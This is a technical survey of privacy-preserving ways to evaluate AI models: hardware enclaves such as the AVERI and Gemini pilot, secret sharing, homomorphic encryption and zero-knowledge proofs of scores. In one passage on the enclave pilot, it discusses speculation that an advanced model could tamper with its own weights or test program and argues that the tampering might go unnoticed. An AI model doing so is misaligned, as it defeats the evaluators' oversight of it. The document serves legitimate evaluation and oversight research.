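In one evaluation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate tests whether a model gives unsafe responses to prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts in each language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. In the other, Singapore's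 AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Both evaluations used PySyft on Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps, which largely match the general procedure for an enclave evaluation. PySyft adds a way to agree on the code. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, they first exchange mock versions to develop against, as in the 2024 rehearsal. They can skip this if the model has a standard interface. Each side then uploads its real files and code, redacting sensitive parts of the code if necessary, and reviews what the other has uploaded. The enclave runs the code only after both sides have approved it, then sends the result to whichever side they have chosen.

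AVERI's run used an enclave that combined Intel TDX with one H100. The enclave returned the model's full responses in encrypted form, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. No other party did so, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own report. AILuminate's official test uses a group of evaluation models to grade responses, so AVERI's grades may not be comparable with the benchmark's published ones.

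Neither Trask and colleagues nor Isaac and colleagues, who announced the evaluations for Google DeepMind, published any scores. The pilot therefore shows that the procedure can be completed, but not how safe the model was. Neither group reported how much the enclave slowed the model down. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of less than 5%, citing a 2023 post in which NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on the H100, but the post doesn't contain that figure. NVIDIA writes there that performance is close to normal when a program does a lot of computing on relatively little input, and that encryption limits transfers between the CPU and GPU to about 4 gigabytes a second. Phala's *Confidential Computing on Nvidia H100 GPU* (2024) does report an overhead below 5% for most typical language-model queries, but Phala sells confidential computing and tested other models. Flash-Lite's slowdown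 may have been similar, or closer to the 15–17% that Wang and colleagues measured on the same type of GPU.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the set-up: AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, outsiders couldn't exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and went ahead with the evaluation. The operating system's source code is public, though, and outsiders have validated the process used to build the system.

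Google's role in the attestation should be the easiest of these to fix. Lugani and Narjala announced in *Verifiable, private AI* (June 2026) that customers of the Google service used for the pilot could have Intel verify the attestation instead. The proprietary code is harder to fix because Google would have to replace it or let an outsider read it.

The pilot mainly supports one of the six claims behind a score, that neither side learned the other's secret. Trask and colleagues don't mention a published hash of the prompts or weights, or a public log of runs. A reader would have to trust AVERI about which prompts it used, how it graded the answers and whether it reported every attempt, and trust Google that the weights were those of the public Flash-Lite. The benchmark's version is also unclear, because the paper gives it as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. A published hash would have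 settled which prompts AVERI used without revealing them.

### How far "cryptographic guarantees" fits

Trask and colleagues write that the method gives "cryptographic guarantees" of secrecy, and Isaac and colleagues describe a cryptographic "box" around the evaluation. Cryptography protects the files on their way into the enclave and lets each side check the signed report. Once the files are inside, what happens to them depends on the hardware and the approved code.

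According to NVIDIA, the H100 GPU computes on unencrypted data and keeps it unencrypted in its own memory, which the company considers safe from "everyday physical attack tools". Hardware barriers rather than encryption therefore protected Gemini's weights and AVERI's prompts in that memory while the model was answering.

The secrecy of AVERI's prompts depended on Intel's and NVIDIA's chips working as designed and on Google not attacking them. Google owned the data centre, so it had the access that the published physical attacks require. By comparison, an evaluator that publishes a salted hash of its test can't change the test undetected unless it can find two inputs with the same hash, no matter who owns the computers.

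Trask and colleagues themselves explain that an enclave isn't a "trustless system". "Hardware-backed guarantees" would be a more accurate name for what they built.

The enclave is still an improvement on a contract. Under a zero-retention agreement, one badly configured log can put the prompts into a training set by accident. To get the prompts in the pilot, Google would probably have had to attack its own system or plant something in the code that AVERI didn't see. A large company seems unlikely to take that risk for a few safety prompts. An evaluator with a more valuable test, such as one that decides whether a model may be released, should probably insist on a different cloud provider and full inspection of the code.

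One further suggestion in the paper looks doubtful. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt immediately if an advanced model tampered with its own weights or test program, because the hash would no longer match. But in the process they describe, each layer of software is hashed as it loads, so a later change would probably go unnoticed unless another program kept checking.

### Hospital scans and access to a model's internals

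MedPerf, another MLCommons project, applies the same technology to medicine. It normally sends an AI model to each hospital for testing, which keeps patient data on site but can expose the model to the hospital. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that MedPerf now also runs in enclaves on Google's cloud, using Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. Researchers at Indiana University, Northwestern University and the University of Alberta are involved in using it to test brain-tumour models on private MRI scans from several countries.

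In one example from this work, a model was 95% accurate at one hospital and 63% at another. Mitchell doesn't specify whether both figures came from enclave runs. A verified score of 95% from the first hospital would have been genuine but badly misleading for the second. Making private data easier to use therefore has a benefit beyond secrecy, because developers can test a model in more places.

The trust arrangement is also better than in the Gemini pilot. Google runs the computers, but the secrets belong to hospitals and the models' developers, so Google has less reason to look at them. However, patients have more to lose from a leak, because a hospital can't replace their scans the way an evaluator can replace its questions.

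Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has used enclaves to give evaluators deeper access to a model. It worked with Tinfoil, a company that hosts programs in enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) is Tinfoil's account of the trial, which ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. An evaluator could use this set-up to record the numbers passing between the model's layers, which may reveal problems that the model's answers don't. The account doesn't mention a developer taking part, so the trial tested the technology more than it tested how a developer and an evaluator would negotiate access.

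Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the recording tool attached. The tool can't record while GPU commands are bundled together, so it switches bundling off, and hundreds of commands per token then cross the encrypted link separately. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, the tool made generation about 3.5 times slower even without encryption. They think a redesigned tool could avoid much of the added slowdown by switching off bundling only for the layers being recorded.

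Deeper access also gives the evaluator more chances to extract the developer's secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a standard interface for such measurements and limits on what can leave the enclave. It treats the underlying enclave technology as ready for use, but the measurement layer as a design still to be built and tested.

### Why agreement takes longer than computing

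Trask and colleagues conclude from the 2024 rehearsal and the Gemini pilot that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. They don't report how many hours or how much money these took in 2026. The only measurement is from the rehearsal, where human work took almost 27 of the 28 minutes. The rehearsal used five rows of public data and a public model, so an evaluation with trade secrets on both sides almost certainly takes far longer.

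An enclave can show that it ran the approved program, but people have to decide whether to approve it. Faster chips don't shorten this review, in which each side has to check that the other's code can't send out its secrets, and check again whenever the code changes.

The hardware also doesn't settle legal questions, such as who may publish the result and who is liable for a leak. In the AVERI evaluation, MLCommons had obtained the prompts from companies under strict non-disclosure terms. Presumably somebody had to confirm that those terms allowed the prompts to be sent, even encrypted, to a computer in Google's data centre.

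OpenMined lists other practical obstacles from its years of pilots. Organisations are reluctant to allow new connections through their firewalls, they update shared software at different times, and they may disagree about which infrastructure to trust. PySyft can organise submissions and approvals, but it can't resolve either side's security concerns.

If several evaluators used the same test program, a developer could review it once and then approve new sets of prompts without reading new code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) likewise argues that routine scrutiny will need "streamlined bureaucratic procedures" as well as suitable technology.

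Participants in the 2024 rehearsal wanted something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website, and Trask and colleagues have made this a long-term goal. The lock icon works because browser makers decide in advance which certificate issuers to trust. Evaluations would similarly need an organisation to review enclave programs and publish the hashes of those it approved, and everyone else would have to trust its judgement. A developer's private inference code would remain the hardest part to approve, because the reviewer would need permission to read it.

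## Scoring by secure multi-party computation

An enclave protects both secrets only if the chip works as designed and nobody attacks the machine. Secure multi-party computation removes that dependence on hardware. The evaluator and developer each use their own computer and exchange messages that look random, and at the end they learn the score. This requires far more computing and network traffic than an enclave does.

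### Adding and multiplying secret shares

The usual method is *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. For example, suppose the developer has a single weight, w = 7, the evaluator has a single input, x = 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 100 (only the last two digits are kept). The developer picks a random number, 45, sends it to the evaluator and keeps 62, because 62 + 45 = 107, which becomes 7. The evaluator splits 5 in the same way, sending 31 and keeping 74. The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from 45, since 45 was equally likely to be picked whatever the weight was.

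To add the two secrets, each party adds its own shares, without sending any messages. The developer gets 62 + 31 = 93, and the evaluator gets 45 + 74 = 119, or 19 modulo 100. These add up to 112, or 12, which is 7 + 5.

Multiplication needs help from random values prepared in advance, called a *Beaver triple*. These are two random numbers a and b and their product c, all of them shared so that neither party knows them. The parties work out shares of d = w − a and e = x − b and then open both, meaning that they exchange the shares and see the values. As Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, set out, the product then follows from

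wx = c + db + ea + de

Each party puts its own shares of a, b and c into this formula, and one of them adds de.

| Value | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 62 | 45 | 7 |
| x | 31 | 74 | 5 |
| a | 90 | 14 | 4 |
| b | 71 | 31 | 2 |
| c = ab | 25 | 83 | 8 |
| d = w − a (opened) | 72 | 31 | 3 |
| e = x − b (opened) | 60 | 43 | 3 |
| wx | 17 | 18 | 35 |

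Opening d = 3 doesn't reveal the weight, because a could have been any value. But each triple must be used only once. If the parties used the same a for two weights, the opened values would reveal the difference between the weights.

In the fastest systems, the triples are made by a *dealer*, a third party that hands out random values and never receives the questions or the weights. The dealer must not collude with either party. If it told the evaluator that a = 4, the evaluator could add the opened 3 and get the weight. The two parties can also make the triples themselves with more cryptography, but this takes much longer.

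### Why comparisons cost more than matrix products

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which suits secret sharing because the parties can mask whole matrices. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix by the numbers for 100 tokens takes about 1.7 billion multiplications. With a triple made of matrices, the parties open only one masked value for each entry of the two matrices, about 17 million in total, and can send them all at once.

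Comparisons are harder because the developer can't tell a secret's sign from its own share. Let 0 to 49 stand for positive numbers and 50 to 99 for negative ones. If the developer's share is 62 and the evaluator's is 45, the secret is 7. If the developer's share is still 62 but the evaluator's is 25, the secret is 87, which stands for −13.

One solution is *function secret sharing*. The dealer picks a random mask r and gives each party a key for the comparison. The parties reveal x + r, and each applies its key to the sum to get a share of the answer. This takes only one exchange of messages, but every comparison needs new keys. Xue and colleagues report that one 128-token input uses up 17.1 GB of material prepared in advance for BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, and 256 GB for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

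*Softmax*, which turns a list of numbers into positive proportions that add up to one, combines several of these awkward steps. The parties have to find the largest number by repeated comparison, subtract it from the rest, approximate the exponential of each result, add up the exponentials, and approximate the division of each by the total. They also have to round after multiplying decimals, because the shares are whole numbers. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, found that these non-matrix steps took up 56% of the running time and 54% of the traffic when an earlier system, SIGMA, ran BERT-Base.

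The approximations don't necessarily distort the score much. In Ma and colleagues' tests on small models, accuracy with this arithmetic stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary result.

### From a shared question to a shared mark

In the running example, the developer first splits all its weights and sends the evaluator one share of each. Question 137 then goes through these steps.

1. The evaluator turns the question into numbers, splits them and sends one share of each to the developer. It does the same with the correct option, C, written as 3.
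2. The parties work through the model's layers together, holding shares of every intermediate value.
3. They end up with shares of four numbers, which are the model's scores for A, B, C and D. Comparing these gives them shares of the chosen option.
4. They test whether the chosen option equals the correct one. This gives them shares of z_137, the correct-answer bit.

After 500 questions, each party adds up its shares of the bits without sending any messages. If they work modulo 1,000, the developer's total might be 873 and the evaluator's 537. They exchange these totals and add them to get 1,410, which is 410 modulo 1,000, the model's score.

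Neither party learns which questions the model got right. This protects the test but prevents the evaluator from studying the model's mistakes. The amount of computation also reveals roughly how long each question is, unless the evaluator pads them all to the same length.

### What happens if someone cheats

According to Rajore and colleagues, systems of this kind assume that everyone knows the model's architecture, because both computers must carry out its operations. An enclave can keep both the architecture and the weights secret.

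The fastest protocols also assume that both sides follow the rules and at most try to learn something from the messages they receive. Cryptographers call such parties *semi-honest*, and *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, calls this a common assumption in the field. It is a weak basis for a benchmark, because the developer in the example could send 943 instead of 873 in the last step. The total would then be 480, a score of 96%, and the evaluator could not detect the change.

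Protocols with *malicious security* detect this kind of cheating. The parties give every shared value v a tag equal to Δv, where Δ is a secret number that neither of them knows in full. They calculate modulo a large prime and share the tag as they share v. To pass the check, a developer that adds 70 to its share of the total must also add 70Δ to its share of the tag, and it can only guess that number. With the prime that Xue and colleagues use, 2^61 − 1, a guess has about one chance in 2 × 10^18 of being right. If the check fails, the honest party stops.

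This protection requires moderately more time and prepared material. Using a performance model, Xue and colleagues estimate that a dealer-based system with malicious security needs 43.9 seconds and 37.6 GB of prepared material per input for BERT-Base, compared with 18.8 seconds and 17.1 GB for a semi-honest one. Other teams are narrowing the gap. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report speeds comparable to semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2, excluding preparation, and Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) make secure comparisons with smaller keys.

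Xue and colleagues' design is even faster, at about 3.8 seconds in their model, because a protected module beside each GPU makes the keys on the spot. But these modules have access to the inputs, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks. An evaluator willing to accept these weaknesses could use an enclave instead.

Malicious security leaves two gaps. First, a party can still quit, for instance after seeing a score it dislikes, so a public log of started runs is as useful here as it is for enclaves. Second, the tags protect values only after a party has entered them. The developer could enter a different model from the one it committed to, or the evaluator could enter an easier test, and the protocol would correctly compute a score for the wrong model or test. The evaluator therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof here too, to show that it entered the committed test, and the developer needs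 a similar proof for its weights.

Secure multi-party computation gives outside readers less assurance than it gives the two parties. An honest evaluator can be sure that the developer didn't tamper with the calculation, but the run doesn't produce a signed record as an enclave does. If the two organisations agreed to announce a score of 96%, an outside reader couldn't check it.

### TRUCE

Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft built TRUCE to let a benchmark's owner and a model's owner choose among these arrangements. Its software, released in May 2024, issues a temporary certificate for each run so that the parties can identify each other, and posts the result on a public leaderboard. For two-party computation it uses SIGMA, a semi-honest system that runs on GPUs.

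The team used public models and tests to compare a trusted third party, an enclave and two-party computation. Each computer had one H100 GPU, and a 24 Gbit/s link connected the two computers in the two-party runs.

| Model and test | Items | Third party, seconds per item | Enclave, seconds per item | Two-party, seconds per item | Two-party traffic, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 1.32 | 1,442 |
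| Airavata, IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.0083 | 0.0085 | 12.16 | 75,711 |
| Llama-2-7B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 12.27 | 198,997 |
| VGG16 (images), ImageNet | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.33 | 3,167 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. At these speeds, Llama-2-7B would finish the test in 4.6 minutes with a third party or an enclave and in 17.6 hours with two-party computation, about 230 times as long. The team extrapolated these totals from ten samples of 100 tokens each. The factor of 230 may also understate the slowdown. Airavata, a Hindi model of about the same size, took nearly as long under two-party computation but ran six times faster without it, so two-party computation slowed it by a factor of over 1,400.

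Each LAMBADA item generates about 39 GB of traffic. A 24 Gbit/s link carries 3 GB a second, so sending 39 GB in one direction would take 12.9 seconds, slightly longer than the 12.27 seconds the team measured for the whole item. The data presumably flowed both ways at once, which would reduce the minimum to about 6.4 seconds, so the network was busy for at least half of the run. Over a 1 Gbit/s connection between two offices, the traffic alone would take more than nine days for the full test set.

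The 39 GB figure also seems to leave out the dealer's keys, because Xue and colleagues report 256 GB for a slightly longer input to the same model.

### Faster systems since 2024

*Puma* (2023) was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model under secure computation, and it took about five minutes to generate one token. *SIGMA* later ran the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in 44 seconds. Progress on two-party systems has been slower since then. Ma and colleagues processed a 64-token input to LLaMA-7B in 8.9 seconds, compared with 10.9 seconds for SIGMA on the same pair of newer GPUs, and reduced the size of the one-time keys from 146 GB to 134 GB.

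These times leave out much of the delay that a real network would add. For BERT-Base, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds but projected 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 over a long-distance one. Their system also assumes semi-honest parties and needs a dealer. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review from November, finds that most work on cryptographic inference still stops at models the size of BERT.

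*SecureRouter* (2026) speeds up secure inference by choosing a model for each input from an encrypted pool. This may suit a customer who wants a quick answer, but it doesn't suit a benchmark, where the evaluator wants the score of one particular model.

### Homomorphic encryption

With *homomorphic encryption*, one side computes on data that the other side has encrypted. The evaluator encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, which runs the model on them without being able to read them. The developer returns encrypted answers, and the evaluator decrypts and marks them. This method needs no dealer, and the weights stay on the developer's computers.

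Secure multi-party computation keeps the developer's model and the evaluator's test secret, but it does little to ensure that the score is correct. The evaluator can't tell which model the developer used, and the developer has to trust the evaluator's marking because it never sees the answers.

Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted file and can add and multiply them. Other functions, including softmax, have to be approximated by polynomials. Each multiplication uses up some of the file's capacity for further computation. When none is left, a slow operation called *bootstrapping* restores it. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping took 1.8 of the 3.0 seconds that a GPU needed to run each layer of Llama-3-8B for one token.

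*CryptoGen* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. It uses homomorphic encryption to compute matrix products without exchanging messages, and secret sharing to compute the other steps without polynomials. For inputs of 128 to 512 tokens, it generated each token 4.4 to 7.6 times faster than earlier secure systems that weren't designed for generating text.

Purely homomorphic systems have improved quickly in 2026. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) handled prompts of 4,096 tokens but encrypted only the last 128. Themis, an open-source system for Llama-3-8B (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), took 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on the same type of GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s.

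Generating text is slower, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In most systems the client also has to decrypt each result, pick the next token and send it back encrypted. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) moves this step to the server, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready.

| Source | Model | GPUs | Prompt | Each generated token |
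|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 s | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | Included in next column | 97 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | 366 s | Not reported |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s | Not reported |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 1 H100 | 4,630 s | 544 s |

In *SoK*, a survey of such systems, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) put the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference at roughly four orders of magnitude, which they consider impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for an answer. A benchmark run can take longer. A more important problem for scoring is that only 20% of the implementations they surveyed both ran a standard model unchanged and kept the whole prompt encrypted. If the developer has to retrain or alter a model to run it under encryption,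 the score applies to the altered version.

### The price of long answers

If the model in the running example has about 7 billion parameters and answers with a single letter, any of the faster methods is practical. At TRUCE's 12.27 seconds per question, 500 questions take 1.7 hours and about 19,000 GB of traffic. The eight-GPU setup used by You and colleagues takes three hours for the same number of questions.

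Suppose a model reasons before answering and writes 2,000 tokens per answer, or a million in total. Ma and colleagues don't report a time per generated token, but LLaMA-7B took 5.6 seconds for a 16-token input and 8.9 seconds for a 64-token one. Extrapolating linearly to a single token gives about 5 seconds. For the ordinary GPU, the table below uses the 202 tokens a second that Schnabl and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model.

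| Method | Seconds per token | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU | 0.005 | 1.4 hours |
| Two-party computation, extrapolated from Ma and colleagues | About 5 | 58 days |
| Homomorphic, Park and colleagues, 8 GPUs | 33 | 1 year |
| Homomorphic, Yu and colleagues, 1 GPU | 97 | 3 years |

These rough figures are probably low for two-party computation, since they ignore network delays and the extra work as each answer gets longer. The questions are independent, so the parties could run them in parallel. With 500 pairs of GPUs, the 58 days would shrink to about three hours. The total would still be about 2,800 GPU-hours, or around $8,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

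Sending the keys could take longer than the computation. Based on Ma and colleagues' figures, the keys probably take up about 1.4 GB for each token plus a fixed 48 GB for each pass through the model. If the parties could reuse the fixed part, a million tokens would need 1.4 million GB of keys, which TRUCE's link would take five days to carry. If they couldn't, the keys would total 49 million GB and take about six months.

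The strongest proprietary models are also much larger than 7 billion parameters. Many models save work by using only some of their weights for each token. Which weights they use depends on the question, so the parties would have to hide that choice, most simply by computing with all the weights.

An evaluator could reduce the computation from 58 days to about six by using a randomness beacon to pick 50 of the 500 questions, but the standard error of the score would rise from 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

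## Zero-knowledge proofs of benchmark performance

Secure multi-party computation can protect both secrets, but it gives outside readers nothing to check. A zero-knowledge proof is a file that anyone can check at any time, without special hardware or contact with the evaluator or developer.

### Public questions with secret answers

The simplest kind of proof covers a model's answers but not the model itself. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) proposes a benchmark with public problems and private answers. A developer runs its model on the problems, then proves that the model's answers are correct without publishing them. This is meant to keep the answers out of training data while letting everyone examine the problems, which a hidden test doesn't allow.

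Some of the problems are *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT) problems. Each is a list of conditions, or clauses, on variables that can be true or false, and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. One clause might be

x1 or not x2 or x3

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause fails only when x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, so it holds exactly when

(1 − x1) · x2 · (1 − x3) = 0

In the failing case, the product is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. Changing x3 to 1 makes the last factor zero, so the product is zero. Every clause becomes an equation like this, and another equation, x(1 − x) = 0, restricts each variable to 0 or 1. A calculation written as additions and multiplications is called a *circuit*. The developer proves that it knows values that satisfy all the equations, and nobody else learns those values.

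The other problems are *discrete logarithms*. A tiny example is to find x such that 3^x leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, because 81 = 4 × 17 + 13. For the circuit, the developer writes x in binary, with bits b_0, b_1, b_2 and so on, and multiplies together one factor for each bit:

1 + b_i · (3^(2^i) − 1)

The factor is 3^(2^i) if bit b_i is 1, and 1 if it is 0. For x = 4, only b_2 is 1, so the product is 3^4.

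Both types of problem suit this method because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A SAT problem may have many solutions, and the circuit accepts any of them, whereas an answer in Hashmarks must match the hashed one exactly. Zhao and colleagues tested frontier language models and report that the benchmark separated stronger models from weaker ones and that the proofs were practical to make and check.

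### Who found the answer?

A P4Bench proof shows that the developer has a correct answer, but not that its model found it. Ordinary programs have solved SAT problems for decades. *SATQuest* (2025), another benchmark that gives SAT problems to language models, checks the models' answers with PySAT, a package that also includes solvers. A developer could run such a solver on P4Bench's problems and prove every answer without using its model.

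Harder problems wouldn't fix this. A SAT problem too hard for a good solver would probably also be too hard for a language model working without tools. Similarly, any discrete logarithm that a model can work out in text is small enough for a short program to solve.

A developer could also solve the public problems with software and train its next model on the answers. Zhao and colleagues call their framework "contamination-proof", which is too strong unless the evaluator keeps replacing the problems. The proofs remove the need to trust an evaluator's grading, but readers still have to trust the developer about which model, if any, produced the answers.

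### Stating the full claim

To show that a particular model earned a score, the proof has to cover the model's own calculations. In the running example, the public would know the architecture M, a commitment C_w to the weights, a commitment C_T to the test, the number of questions t = 500 and the score s = 410. The prover claims to know weights w, items x_i, labels l_i and random values ρ_w and ρ_T such that

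Commit(w; ρ_w) = C_w

Commit((x_1, l_1), …, (x_t, l_t); ρ_T) = C_T

z_1 + z_2 + … + z_t = s

where z_i is again the correct-answer bit, 1 when M(w, x_i) = l_i. Cryptographers call the public values the *statement* and the secret ones the *witness*.

If the test is public, its items become part of the statement and C_T is unnecessary. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines its claims about language models this way. The architecture, the test sequences, a commitment to the weights and the claimed value are public, while the weights and intermediate results are secret. The claimed value can be a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, instead of a number of correct answers.

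Without the commitment to the weights, the developer could build a new model that stores the answer key and truthfully prove that this model gets all 500 questions right. Readers also need to know that the developer published the commitment, C_w, before seeing the questions, because a committed model could contain the answer key too.

### Turning a model into a circuit

Circuits use whole numbers, so the prover first has to round the model's weights. Suppose one step of the model multiplies the weights 0.37 and −1.24 by the inputs 2.50 and 0.80 and adds the results. Multiplying all four numbers by 100 gives weights of 37 and −124 and inputs of 250 and 80.

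| Step | Weight | Input | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 250 | 0 | 9,250 |
| 2 | −124 | 80 | 9,250 | −670 |

In every row, the total after the step must equal the total before it plus the weight times the input. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses running totals like this one for matrix products, which are long lists of such sums.

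The result, −670, stands for −0.067 because the weights and inputs were each multiplied by 100. The circuit divides by 100 to return to the scale of the inputs and rounds to −7, which stands for −0.07. A large model repeats this rounding at every layer, so small errors can add up.

Many of a model's other steps, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. Most systems instead use a *lookup table*, which lists each possible input with the correct output. The prover shows that every input-output pair in its calculation appears in the table. *NanoZK* (2026) uses 16-bit tables, with room for 65,536 entries each, for softmax and other non-linear steps. Using these tables changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, by less than 0.0001. Smaller tables reduce the work but can also reduce accuracy. *TeleSparse*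 narrows the range of numbers the tables must cover. Together with its other changes, this cut proving time by 46% and memory use by 67%, and lowered accuracy by about 1%.

After the last layer, the circuit has to find the option with the highest score. South and colleagues have the prover name the maximum and then check it. Suppose the model's scores for A, B, C and D are 12, 7, 31 and 18, and the prover names 31. The circuit subtracts 30 from each score and applies ReLU:

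(−18, −23, 1, −12) → (0, 0, 1, 0)

Every result must be 0 or 1, and at least one must be 1. If the prover had named 18, the score of 31 would have produced 14, which isn't allowed. Naming 40 would also have failed, because all four results would have been 0.

The 1 in third place means the model chose C. If the correct answer in the key is also C, written as (0, 0, 1, 0), multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives z_i = 1. The circuit does this for all 500 questions and outputs only the total, 410.

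A circuit without a rule for ties could give a perfect score to a model whose weights are all zero. The model would give the four options equal scores, the circuit would turn these into (1, 1, 1, 1), and the model would be marked right on every question. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) cites 141 real-world vulnerabilities in proof systems as a reason to check that a circuit proves what its designers intended. Someone has to review the circuit, just as someone has to review the program in an enclave.

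### How a short proof covers millions of steps

A reader who checked every row of the calculation would do at least as much work as the model, and would see the weights. Proof systems avoid both problems with polynomials. In simplified form, the prover finds polynomials A, B and R whose values at k = 1, 2, …, n are the weight, the input and the running total in row k. The rule for each row becomes

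R(k+1) − R(k) − A(k) · B(k) = 0

The left side is itself a polynomial. It is zero at all of those n points exactly when it is a multiple of

Z(k) = (k − 1)(k − 2) … (k − n)

so the prover also computes the quotient, Q. It commits to all of these polynomials and only then learns a random number r. The reader checks a single equation at that point:

R(r+1) − R(r) − A(r) · B(r) = Q(r) · Z(r)

If even one row is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and can agree at no more than about 2n points for n rows. The largest calculation that South and colleagues list has 9.4 million constraints. If each constraint counts as a row, a false proof could pass at no more than about 19 million of the roughly 10^76 possible values of r in a typical system. The prover computes r by hashing its commitments, so the reader doesn't have to send a value and the prover can't choose one that would let a false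 proof pass. The prover also adds random terms to the polynomials so that their values at r reveal nothing about the weights.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof system needs three properties. *Completeness* means an honest prover with a true claim can always, or almost always, convince the verifier. *Soundness* means no prover with a feasible amount of computing power can get a false claim accepted, except with negligible probability. *Zero knowledge* means the proof reveals nothing about the witness except that the claim is true.

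A proof of a benchmark score needs *knowledge soundness*, which means that the prover must actually have the weights. Formally, an algorithm called an extractor could recover the weights from any prover that succeeds. Ordinary soundness guarantees only that suitable weights exist. An astronomical number of possible weight files share any given 256-bit hash, and some of them would almost certainly answer all 500 questions correctly. Nobody could find those files, and proving that they exist wouldn't show that the prover has one.

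The definition of zero knowledge uses an algorithm called the simulator, which produces fake proofs without knowing the witness, which here includes the model's weights. If nobody can tell the fake proofs from genuine ones, then the genuine proofs reveal nothing about the weights.

In many systems, the simulator can do this only because it has a secret value left over from the system's setup. A dishonest developer with that value could fake a proof of any score. South and colleagues use setup parameters that many people created together, each of whom was supposed to add a random value and then delete it. The parameters are safe as long as at least one contributor did so.

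Their proofs are *zk-SNARKs*, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no interaction between the prover and whoever checks the proof. According to *zkLLMPoT*, the size of such a proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the calculation it covers. The prover does most of the computation.

### From decision trees to convolutional networks

Some of the earliest proofs of accuracy were for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Jiaheng Zhang, Dawn Song and two co-authors published a method in 2020. Decision trees are a good starting point because each prediction follows a single path and needs only a few comparisons.

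A year later, *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) introduced a way to prove that a prediction was correctly computed by a convolutional neural network, the standard type of image classifier at the time. For VGG16, a network with 16 layers and 15 million parameters, the proof took 88.3 seconds to make and 59.3 milliseconds to check, and was 341 kilobytes long. An earlier system, vCNN, would have needed an estimated 1,264 times as long to make a proof for the same network, or about 31 hours. Most of the improvement came from a method designed for convolutions.

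Liu and colleagues' method can also prove a secret network's accuracy on a public dataset, and they demonstrated this with 20 images. That is too few to measure a model, because if the true accuracy were 82%, the score would have a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. Luck and colleagues found that the proof of accuracy also lacks a precise security definition, so its exact guarantee isn't clear. The proof of a single prediction does have one, and it achieves knowledge soundness with a suitable commitment scheme.

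*Mystique*, also from 2021, handled larger networks. It proved a prediction by the 101-layer ResNet-101 in 28 minutes when both the image and the model were private, and in five minutes when the model was public. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, fell by 0.02%.

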